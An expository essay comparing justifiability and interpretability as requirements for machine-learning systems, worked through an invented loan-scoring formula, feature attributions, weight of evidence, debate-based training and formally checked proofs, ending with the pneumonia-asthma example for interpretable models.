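# Justifiability and interpretability as requirements for machine-learning systems

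## What the two requirements ask for

Justifiability and interpretability are separate requirements that people can place on a machine-learning system. A system is justifiable if someone can show that its outputs are right or reasonable. It is interpretable if people can extract knowledge from it about the relationships it has learned. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other, but the two are easy to confuse because both seem to address the complaint that nobody knows why the computer decided as it did.

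In machine learning, a program derives a rule, called a model, from examples, so no programmer has to write the rule. A model takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a number, a label or a paragraph of text. Each kind of fact is called a feature. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical model for credit. The model's features include income, existing debt and credit history, and its output is the estimated probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The lender rejects applicants whose probability is above a set threshold.

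Software engineers class justifiability and interpretability as non-functional requirements, which concern how well a system must do its work rather than what it must do. For a loan system, returning a decision on every application is a functional requirement, while keeping applicants' data secure is a non-functional one. In *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) borrow a broader definition from the researcher Glinz: "an attribute of or a constraint on a system".

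### The definitions and their neighbours

*Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022) lists 35 non-functional requirements and defines each in a sentence or so. It defines justifiability as the ability to show that an output of the system is "right or reasonable", and interpretability as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. It lists explainability and transparency separately. Explainability is the extent to which people can explain the system's internal mechanics in human terms, and transparency is the extent to which a user can infer why the system made a particular decision.

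The three researchers based these working definitions on their own experience and a small sample of papers, websites, blogs and forums, but the wording does mark two real differences. Justifiability is a property of individual outputs, whereas interpretability is a property of the model, regardless of the case. And only justifiability implies a judgment of quality. A terrible model can be perfectly interpretable, explainable and transparent, but nobody can show that an output is right or reasonable unless it is. Habibullah and colleagues grouped all four requirements under understanding a system's decisions. The part of justifiability that concerns showing an output is right would fit equally well with accuracy and correctness, which they put in another group, because it requires checking the output.

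They also searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, to see how much had been written about each requirement. Up to September 2021, a search for "interpretability" together with "machine learning" or one of four related phrases returned 2,418 results. The same search for "justifiability" returned 3, and after reading their titles and abstracts, they judged none relevant. Transparency had 851 results and explainability 706, and in a sample of 50 for each they judged 44 relevant.

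Nobody screened the 2,418 results, so that figure is an upper limit. More importantly, the search looked for a word, and most existing writing about how to defend a system's outputs used "justification" or "explanation" instead. Habibullah and colleagues suspected that different vocabulary also explained why their search for another requirement, retrainability, found nothing. The justifiability count is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone had treated justifiability as a requirement under that name, but weak evidence about anything else. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) still calls "justifiable AI" a novel term, scarcely present in the literature. Practitioners may be ahead of researchers here, since a later survey by Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff found that respondents from industry gave both requirements more importance than academics did.

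Other authors use the same words differently. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing and, following Biran and Cotton (2017) in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, defines it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. That is close to what Habibullah and colleagues call transparency. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) uses interpretability to refer to internal mechanics and explainability to mean giving a reason or justification for one output after the fact, which nearly reverses the definitions on the 2022 list. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) needed a footnote after publication because it had quoted a definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability. Chazette, Brunotte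 and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, conclude that no single definition is enough, because a system is explainable with respect to some aspect of it, to some addressee, in some context.

Usage of "justification" also varies. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) reports that some authors treat it as a synonym of explanation and others as a separate category. The underlying distinction is more consistent than the terminology. Miller, again following Biran and Cotton, says that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. For Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, justifications are good reasons for a decision and explanations are the actual reasons, and the two may coincide. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) gives an example from software that labels photographs. Someone asks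 why the software labelled a picture "skiing". One answer is that the software concentrated on a certain region of the picture, which describes the computation. Another is that the man is on a snowy hill and wearing skis, which is evidence for the label whether or not the software used the snow.

The idea is older than current machine learning. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), designers of early expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules, found that putting the rules into words was not enough and began to add justifications. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) does not separate the two so cleanly. It treats an explanation as part of a justification, which first identifies the factors behind the decision and then argues that the decision was right and just. This notion of justification is stricter than Miller's because it rules out a defence that ignores how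 the decision was made.

### Right and reasonable

In the phrase "right or reasonable", an output is right if it matches the truth and reasonable if someone can defend it by a stated standard using what was known at the time.

Some outputs are easy to check against the truth. If a program reads a payslip and returns a monthly income, a loan officer can compare the figure with the payslip. A prediction can be checked only later, and if the lender refuses the loan, it can never be checked, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. For refusals, then, the lender can usually show only that the decision was reasonable.

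A decision can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that 30 of every 100 past borrowers in an applicant's position defaulted, and that the lender's published limit is 10 in 100. Refusing everyone in that position is reasonable by the lender's standard, but it is a mistake in about 70 cases out of 100, since those people would have repaid. A lender that refused people by lottery would turn away some who were going to default, and those refusals would be right even though nobody could defend them.

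Some authors apply the term "justification" to the use of a model as a whole rather than to its individual decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), developers and authorities must justify using a model across everyone who might be subject to it by showing that it is reliable. A lender could justify its model in this sense with a long record of good predictions and still have no justification for a particular refusal.

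### An invented loan model

An invented lender can make the contrast concrete. Its model is one line of arithmetic:

Score = 1.0 − 4.0D + 0.3J − 1.5M

D is the share of an applicant's income that goes on debt payments, J is the number of years she has been in her job, and M is the number of payments she has missed in the past year. The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. One applicant spends 45 percent of her income on debt payments, has been in her job for a year and has missed no payments. She scores 1.0 − 1.8 + 0.3 − 0 = −0.5, so the lender refuses her.

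| | Weight | This applicant | Average among refused applicants | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share (D) | −4.0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Years in job (J) | +0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Missed payments (M) | −1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score | | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |

The model is inherently interpretable, meaning its form is simple enough for people to read the learned relationships directly. One missed payment subtracts 1.5 points, as much as five years in a job adds. Spending ten more percentage points of income on debt subtracts 0.4 points, which takes sixteen months in the job to offset. These relationships hold for every applicant, and they are the kind of knowledge interpretability is meant to provide. A credit analyst could learn from them, or could object that one missed payment should not cancel five years of steady work. They do not establish whether the lender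 was right to refuse this woman.

With a more complicated model, practitioners often fall back on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. One common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. Tajouri and colleagues set out how the method SHAP does this: it starts from the model's average output and divides the distance from there to the case at hand among the features. For a weighted sum like the invented model, if one treats the features as independent, each share is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. Starting from the all-applicant average of 0.7, the shares are:

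- debt share: −4.0 × (0.45 − 0.30) = −0.6
- years in job: 0.3 × (1 − 5) = −1.2
- missed payments: −1.5 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.6

They add up to −1.2, which takes 0.7 down to −0.5. On this reckoning her short time in the job counted against her twice as heavily as her debts. (Starting from the average refused applicant would give different shares, because the comparison is then with different people.)

Another kind is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. The lender would have approved her if her debt payments had been under 32.5 percent of her income, or if she had been in her job for more than two years and eight months. She can act on this, and Tajouri and colleagues rate this kind of message as more helpful to an applicant than being told only that her income is below the required threshold. But it doesn't explain why the lender chose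 those thresholds.

To justify the refusal, the lender would instead state its standard, which is not to lend where more than 10 in 100 comparable borrowers have defaulted. It would then produce records showing, say, that 30 in 100 borrowers defaulted when their debt payments exceeded 40 percent of income and they had been in their job for less than two years. Finally, it would point to the payslip and loan statements that put the applicant in that group. This justification doesn't use the weights 4.0 and 0.3, and it would be just as strong if a different model had produced the score. The applicant could challenge it, but on different grounds. She might dispute the records, argue that her clean payment history belongs in the comparison, or object that 10 in 100 is too strict a limit.

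Whether a decision can be justified depends on the standard applied. In a hypothetical example from Tajouri and colleagues, a lender defends a refusal by citing a credit policy that bars loans to anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45 percent. The lender could not use that rule alone to defend refusing an applicant whose ratio is exactly 45 percent.

### Four combinations

A system can meet both requirements, only one, or neither, because justifiability concerns its outputs and interpretability concerns the model. If the lender's records are as supposed, the invented model meets both, since anyone can read its weights and the lender can defend the refusal.

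If the lender adds a term that takes 0.8 off the score of anyone who lives in certain postcodes, the model is as readable as before. An applicant with a debt share of 0.30, one year in her job and no missed payments scores 0.1 and gets the loan. An otherwise identical applicant in one of the listed postcodes scores −0.7 and is refused. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into credit scoring by proxy, and he notes that the EU's consumer credit directive ties the assessment to relevant information about the consumer's own financial and economic circumstances. The lender could be right that people in those postcodes default more often, and the term would then be useful for prediction, but that gives no reason to hold this applicant responsible for her neighbours' defaults. Interpretability helps here because a reader of the formula can spot the postcode term at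 once, but it doesn't make the refusal easier to defend.

In the reverse case, the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, with a million weights that nobody can make sense of. If the network also gives the original applicant a failing score, the lender's case for refusing her is unchanged, because the standard, the records and the payslip are all outside the network. The weakness of this example is that the network may have marked her down for an unrelated reason, and the lender's defence would be the same. A program that reads payslips is a clearer example. It too can be a network that nobody can interpret, but an officer can still check each figure it returns against the payslip.

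A system meets neither requirement when nobody can understand how the model works and nobody can give a reason for a decision beyond the model's output. Górski gives the Dutch childcare benefits cases as a real example. Opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and the authorities could offer little justification beyond the tools' output.

There are three views on what to require of a machine-learning system. Górski would require justification, as would Muralidharan and Savulescu, because they think understanding why a decision is correct helps the people subject to it more than seeing how the algorithm works. Advocates of interpretable models would require a model that people can read, at least where the stakes are high, because a justification written without seeing the computation can hide what the computation did. Others would require neither, only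 tests showing that the system's outputs are right often enough under the conditions in which people will use it.

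## The case for demanding a justification

A lender that refuses someone a loan could tell her how its software reached the decision, or it could give her good reasons for it. People who would require justification think the lender owes her the reasons, and that even an accurate account of the computation doesn't supply them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* credits the computer scientist Ed Felten with a short version of this complaint, that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how that fits a legal or moral code.

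The argument is at least as much about engineering as about morals. The engineering argument came first, and it arose from a program that recommended doses of a heart drug.

### What a program's trace leaves out

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but it is poisonous in excess, and some patients tolerate much less of it than others. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) describes having medical students and fellows run the program in 1979 and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program's own explanation routines could not have answered this question. Swartout did not formally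 analyze the transcripts, so they show only that such questions come up.

Those routines translated the program's code into English, along with the trace, a record of the steps the program took for a particular patient. In the code for calcium, roughly, if the patient's blood calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. A doctor who asked why the program was asking for the calcium level learned that it was beginning therapy, that one step in this was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking calcium.

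All of this was true, and because the explanations came straight from the code, they always matched what it did. But they didn't explain why calcium matters. High calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, so the two together are dangerous. The programmer needed to know this to write the rule, but the program could apply the rule without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe.

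Swartout rejects the obvious fix, which is for the programmer to write the reasons down as text and have the program display them. The programmer would have to anticipate every question, and someone could change the code without changing the text, or the reverse, so nothing guarantees that the displayed reasons match what the program does. The same worry applies to any justification that someone produces separately from the system.

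### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout's own solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the dosing program itself and kept a record of why each piece was there. Swartout gives it five parts, which handle calcium as follows:

1. The domain model holds facts about causes. High calcium increases automaticity, low potassium does too, and so does digitalis. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. The model contains no instructions about what to do.
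2. The domain principles hold the know-how. The relevant one has a goal (anticipate toxicity), a pattern to match against the domain model (a finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes) and a method (if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it).
3. The writer, an automatic programmer, starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into narrower goals. At "anticipate toxicity", it searches the domain model for the pattern and finds two matches, high calcium and low potassium. It makes a copy of the method for each, with the blanks filled in, and goes on subdividing until only basic operations such as multiplication remain.
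4. The refinement structure is the tree of goals that the writer leaves behind. It links every step of the finished program to the goals above it.
5. When a doctor asks why the program wants the calcium level, the English generator finds the current step in the tree and turns the goal, the matching facts and the method into sentences.

In the sample session, the doctor learns that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that high calcium also increases automaticity, and that the system therefore reduces the dose if it finds high calcium. The doctor had already asked about potassium, so the generator shortened the answer and pointed out the similarity. Swartout attributes the improvement to the refinement structure rather than better writing, since the language routines differed little from the old ones.

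A doctor can dispute an answer like this by arguing, for example, that the high reading is a laboratory error or that the causal claim is out of date. But if someone had entered a false causal claim in the domain model, XPLAIN would have produced an equally fluent justification for a bad dose. The answer also justifies reducing the dose without justifying the size of the reduction.

Swartout could recover the reasons because people already had them. Doctors knew about automaticity before anyone wrote the calcium rule. With machine learning, there may be no such knowledge to recover. In the invented loan model, the training procedure made a year in a job worth 0.3 points because that value fitted the records of past borrowers. Nobody chose that exact value for a financial reason. Anyone who wants to justify a learned model's output therefore has to assemble the reasons afterwards, from the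 records, the model or some standard outside both.

### How a decision came about and why it is right

Defenders of justification argue that people often justify a conclusion after reaching it, and are right to, even if it sounds like making excuses. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists establish whether it is correct. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it, regardless of how he thought of it.

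Górski applies the distinction to credit by comparing credit decisions with court judgments. Intuition and personal bias may affect how a judge decides a case, but the judgment has to rest on legal sources. Nobody expects the judge to describe their firing neurons or wandering thoughts, and Górski thinks that much of the software for explaining AI offers a comparable description. He also points out that under Polish law, a court is not bound by an expert witness's opinion. Courts rarely depart from such opinions, but a judge cannot justify a ruling just by noting that an expert reached that conclusion. A bank that buys its credit scores from an outside agency is in a similar position, so it should have to do more than report the score.

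According to Górski, the bank should provide a convincing account of the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument linking them to the decision, all in a form that both the applicant and the supervisory authorities can follow. He doesn't think that formulas or numerical weights help an applicant, and figures about the model as a whole can confuse her. For example, income might carry half the weight across all applications even though credit history decided hers. He cites earlier studies, some of them his own, in which software marked the fragments of a text most relevant to a classification, and lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings. Tax lawyers likewise found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with.

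Górski argues that a right to explanation must include a justification, because consumers need knowledge they can act on and technical explanations don't provide it. This doesn't fully support his conclusion, since some technical explanations are easy to act on. The applicant in the loan example can act on her counterfactual explanation by paying down her debts. But if she thinks the lender was wrong to refuse her today, the counterfactual doesn't give her an argument against the refusal. Górski also says that consumers need arguments to challenge a decision, and this supports his conclusion better.

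It is also where Henin and Le Métayer (2021) start in *Beyond Explainability*. For them, a justification depends on some standard outside the system, and a contestation is its mirror image: one argues that an output meets the standard, and the other argues that it doesn't. They consider explainability useful but insufficient for a legitimate decision system when the stakes are high, and they would require justifiability and contestability. (Górski calls justifiable AI a novel term, but Henin and Le Métayer had already made the case for justifiability under that name.)

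The loan example shows why the two requirements go together. An applicant who learns that the weight on debt is −4.0 can dislike the number but has no basis for calling it wrong. She and the lender can, however, disagree about the lender's limit of 10 defaults in 100 comparable borrowers.

The comparison with judges has two weaknesses, though. First, how a judge reached a ruling (the context of discovery) sometimes matters even in court. If a judge admitted in letters to ruling against a defendant because of his race, few people would accept the ruling just because the written judgment cited good law. Second, a judge who has to write down reasons may find while drafting that they don't support the ruling, and change it. A justification written after a model has produced its score doesn't change the score. It can put pressure on the lender, but only if the lender has to reverse any refusal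 it cannot justify.

### Turning a model's weights into reasons

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, give a method for assembling reasons from a model's own weights. They compute two numbers for each feature:

Effect = coefficient × this person's value

Importance = coefficient × average value in the predicted class

The coefficient is the feature's weight. The effect measures how far the feature pushed this particular prediction, and the importance measures how far it usually pushes predictions of the same kind. Comparing effect with importance gives the feature a narrative role, which determines how a written justification should mention it. A feature with high importance and a high effect is normal evidence. If the importance is high but the effect is close to zero, expected evidence is missing. A feature that pushes against the prediction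 is counter-evidence.

The loan applicant's predicted class is "refused", so the signs in the lender's formula have to be reversed to count points towards refusal:

| | Effect | Importance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share | 4.0 × 0.45 = 1.8 | 4.0 × 0.40 = 1.6 | Normal evidence |
| Missed payments | 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | Missing evidence |
| Years in job | −0.3 × 1 = −0.3 | −0.3 × 2 = −0.6 | Counter-evidence |

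The lender could use this to write: "We refused your application because debt payments take up 45 percent of your income, which is typical of the applications we refuse. Most applicants we refuse have also missed payments, and you have not. Your year in your present job counted in your favour, but not enough." This letter is much better than a list of weights because it says explicitly that one of the usual reasons for a refusal is absent, which a feature attribution doesn't do, and the applicant could use that to challenge the decision. Biran and McKeown also tested such texts on people.

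However, the letter conflicts with the SHAP calculation for the same applicant, in which her short time in the job counted against her twice as heavily as her debts did. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Her one year in the job counts against her in SHAP, which compares it with the average of five, but slightly in her favor in Biran and McKeown's effect, which compares it with zero.

Zero is a fragile point of comparison because it depends on how the lender stores the data. Suppose the lender instead records how far each applicant falls short of ten years in the job, and adjusts the constant in the formula so that every score stays the same. The applicant's value is now 9 instead of 1, so her job history has an effect of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points towards refusal and an importance of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. It changes from counter-evidence to normal evidence and becomes the main reason for the refusal,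 although its SHAP share is −1.2 under either coding. A lender that uses the method should check whether it gives the same reasons when the data are recoded in this way.

The method also accepts the model's weights as given. If the formula includes the term that subtracts 0.8 from the score of anyone in certain postcodes, and only a tenth of refused applicants live there, the postcode has an effect of 0.8 and an importance of 0.08. Biran and McKeown would call it exceptional evidence, and the letter would mention it as an unusual but significant reason. The weights can't show whether it is a *good* reason. By the definition used here, the letter is only part of a justification. It shows which facts the model counts towards the refusal, but the lender still has to show that they should count.

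### Weighing the evidence in the records

One way to show that a fact should count is to go back to the records and ask how much more common it is among people who default than among people who repay. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of that ratio the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, adapted it to machine learning. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

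woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight means that the evidence favours the hypothesis, and a negative one means that it counts against it. The weight fits into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, by simple addition:

log-odds of h after the evidence = log-odds of h before it + weight of evidence

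Suppose the lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. Like the applicant, 100 of the 2,000 had debt payments above 40 percent of their income and had been in their jobs for less than two years. Of these similar borrowers, 30 defaulted and 70 repaid. The evidence therefore describes 30 of the 100 defaulters (0.30) and 70 of the 1,900 who repaid (about 0.037). The ratio of these two shares is about 8.1, and its natural logarithm is 2.10.

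Before the evidence, the log-odds of default are log(100/1,900) = −2.94. The evidence against this applicant adds 2.10, which brings the log-odds to −0.85, or odds of 30 to 70. The lender's limit of 10 in 100 corresponds to log-odds of −2.20, so any evidence weighing more than about 0.75 is enough for a refusal.

She might object that this ignores her clean payment record. Her objection can be taken into account by adding another weight of evidence, provided that each new piece of evidence is assessed given what is already known. Suppose that 12 of the 30 defaulters in her group had missed no payments in the year before they applied, compared with 56 of the 70 who repaid. The weight of her clean record is log(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69. The new total is 1.40, and her estimated chance of default falls from 30 in 100 to 12 in 68, or about 18 in 100. The refusal still stands, but by a smaller margin.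 More importantly, she and the lender can now see exactly how much her payment record changed the assessment.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues chose the measure because they wanted explanations to work more like the ones people give each other. In their view, an explanation should contrast the outcome with an alternative, come in separable pieces, and keep the starting odds apart from the evidence about the individual. It should also be as short as possible and explain why every alternative was ruled out. For a diagnosis with many candidates, they propose explaining in stages, for example first why the disease is viral and not bacterial, and then how the viral candidates compare.

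One test of the method used a model that classifies breast tumours, with its 30 measurements sorted into 10 groups. In one case, the starting odds and the radius and area of the cells all counted slightly against malignancy, but the model predicted malignancy because concavity and compactness counted very strongly for it. A doctor could check these reasons against her own knowledge.

The calculation was exact in that example because the model was a simple type that already contained the probabilities the formula needs. Most models don't contain them. To apply the method to a neural network that reads handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had to train a second model to estimate the probabilities, so the weights of evidence also depend on that model's accuracy. The researchers did not test either application on people, but they say that someone should.

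### Convincing and wrong

The refusal could be unjustified even if every figure in the lender's calculation is true, because the lender chose the comparison group. Suppose that among borrowers who also worked in the applicant's occupation, only 9 in 100 defaulted. The lender's own standard would then require it to approve her, but the refusal looks well supported if the lender leaves that fact out. A lender with enough data can probably find some truthful comparison to defend almost any decision. The most serious objection to demanding justifications is that an argument can convince people without justifying its conclusion.

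Language models make such arguments easy to produce. Górski expects that a model could take the facts of a credit case and the output of a feature-attribution program and write a justification that seems convincing. He also notes that these models present false information as fact. To address this, he proposes adding a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge about the most common kinds of credit case, but this research is still in progress and has no results yet.

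People can check the separate claims in a justification, which partly answers the objection. The applicant can check the payslip, and a regulator can check that 30 of those 100 borrowers really did default, so they can catch a false figure however fluent the writing is. Checking works less well against selective use of true facts. To guard against that, the lender could commit to a comparison group before seeing the application, or someone with a reason to look for the missing facts could argue the other side.

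In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) built an opponent into the training of a medical program. They used the hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that uses 44 facts about a patient to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A baseline policy learned from medical results alone, gaining 15 points when a patient survived, losing 15 when a patient died, and gaining or losing smaller amounts during treatment according to a measure of organ failure.

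The policy that was meant to be justifiable also earned points from debates. Whenever it had chosen a treatment, two further programs took turns to pick three facts each from the patient's record, one in support of its choice and the other in support of the baseline's. A program that stood in for a human judge saw only those six facts and scored the two treatments. The policy gained 5 points if its own treatment won and lost 5 if the baseline's did. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, determined how much the debates mattered:

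Reward = (1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward

The judge had learned from pairs of treatments, each containing the one the clinician gave and a random alternative. Sukovic and Radanovic always labelled the clinician's treatment as the better justified. With six facts picked at random, the judge identified the clinician's treatment 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When programs trained to argue picked the facts, its accuracy rose to nearly 90 percent. But the programs argued only for the clinician's treatment, so the increase shows only that they could persuade the judge of something that counted as true. They might have been just as good at persuading it of something false.

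In a test that bears more directly on the objection, Sukovic and Radanovic trained adversaries to persuade the judge to choose the other treatment. When the arguing program had learned to pick evidence without facing an opponent, the adversary reduced the judge's accuracy to 38 percent, worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed at about 85 percent with the programs that had learned by debating. Using the six facts with the largest SHAP shares, with no adversary, gave about 70 percent. So evidence that wins when nobody replies can be very weak, and training against an opponent helps a great deal.

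The judge strongly preferred the choices of debate-trained policies to the baseline's. Sukovic and Radanovic report that this preference came with hardly any loss of medical performance, although varying λ did reveal a trade-off between the two goals. They estimated performance from past records, so no patient received a treatment that the policies chose. No person judged a debate either. And since "justified" meant "what the clinician did", the experiment can't show whether a debate would expose a clinician's mistake. The programs' evidence was also rather limited, because a fact about the patient, such as a low blood-pressure reading, doesn't explain why low blood pressure calls for this drug at this dose. Swartout found the same kind of knowledge missing from the digitalis program's traces.

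A lender could use the idea without training anything, by giving the same file to a second loan officer and asking her to make the best case for approval. If she cited the figure of 9 in 100, the lender would have to explain why it had left out the applicant's occupation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a stronger kind of justification, one that depends little on persuasion. In the programming language Lean, a person or a program can write out a theorem and its proof, and a computer then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms in use. This is true even if the proof came from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

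In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions. Outsiders cannot examine the model, but they don't need to when a theorem has a sound Lean proof, because how the model found the proof has no bearing on whether it is valid. Such theorems are a clear example of the difference between discovering a result and justifying it.

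Someone has to read and judge any proof that has no Lean version. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). About 42 percent of the main results in its October manuscripts have a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On October 7, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, relying on Retraction Watch, traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. Neither article reports whether those three had Lean versions, so the episode isn't a test of Lean, but it does show that a serious error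 can survive in a manuscript that looks finished.

People still have to check several things about a Lean proof. The simplest is whether it is complete, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. The word is easy to search for, and Quartz (2026) reports that it did not appear in the Lean files for ten results OpenAI had announced in August.

It is harder to check that the formal theorem says what it is meant to say. Goldbach's conjecture, which has gone unproved for centuries, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone wrote it in Lean with a faulty definition that counted every odd number as prime. The proof would then take one line, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would rightly accept it. The theorem would be true, but it would not establish Goldbach's conjecture. Only someone who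 knew what a prime is and read the definitions would notice the error. Reading the definitions is much less work than reading a long proof, but it takes expertise.

It therefore matters who writes the formal version. For the August results, thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model formalized each argument. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says its own people helped with the formalization and take responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who relies on the Lean files still has to trust that someone competent checked the formal statements against the original problems.

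A valid proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out, and it may not teach anyone much. Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand the reasoning and build on it. Unclear reasoning is a problem for anyone hoping to learn a new technique, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

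Few decisions about people are enough like theorems to be supported this way. A lender could perhaps prove that its software refuses an applicant only when more than 10 in 100 borrowers in her recorded group have defaulted. If the formal statement expressed exactly this rule, the proof would rule out programming errors and any hidden use of postcodes. But it would take the records and the grouping as given, and the lender would still have to defend the limit of 10 in 100 to the people it turns away.

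## The case for demanding an interpretable model

A lender that uses its records to justify refusing a loan assumes that those records are a good guide to new applicants. People who would require an interpretable model think this assumption often fails. A model can learn something dangerous even from accurate records, and a justification based on the same records will contain the same mistake. They think catching it requires looking at what the model learned.

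### Three standards for an interpretation

In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning in nearly the same words that Habibullah and colleagues later used for interpretability, so the wording of the requirement probably came from the 2019 paper.

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Practitioners usually measure it on cases held back from training. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen.

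An interpretation can fail on any one of these. If the invented loan formula predicts defaults badly, its weight of −1.5 on missed payments describes the model exactly but is a poor guide to how borrowers behave. If an analyst reports that a neural network mostly penalizes debt when it actually relies on postcodes, the description is wrong even if the network predicts well. The formula may also be accurate in both senses but irrelevant to an applicant who only wants to know when to reapply.

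An inherently interpretable model has high descriptive accuracy because the model itself serves as the description. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may have lower predictive accuracy, and they recommend using one where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. In other cases they accept post-hoc methods, which they also count as interpretability, so their definition doesn't require a simple model. The argument for requiring one draws heavily on a medical project from the 1990s.

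### The asthma rule

The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, like the loan formula, and converts it into a probability.

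The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. (Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.) A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home because intensive care had worked for earlier ones.

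The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix that, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. It might have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers the risk, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct it there by changing one weight.

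Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the reason is again that these patients get care earlier and more aggressively. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk by Caruana, adds that the original network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody had noticed because the rule-learning program happened to produce no rules about them.

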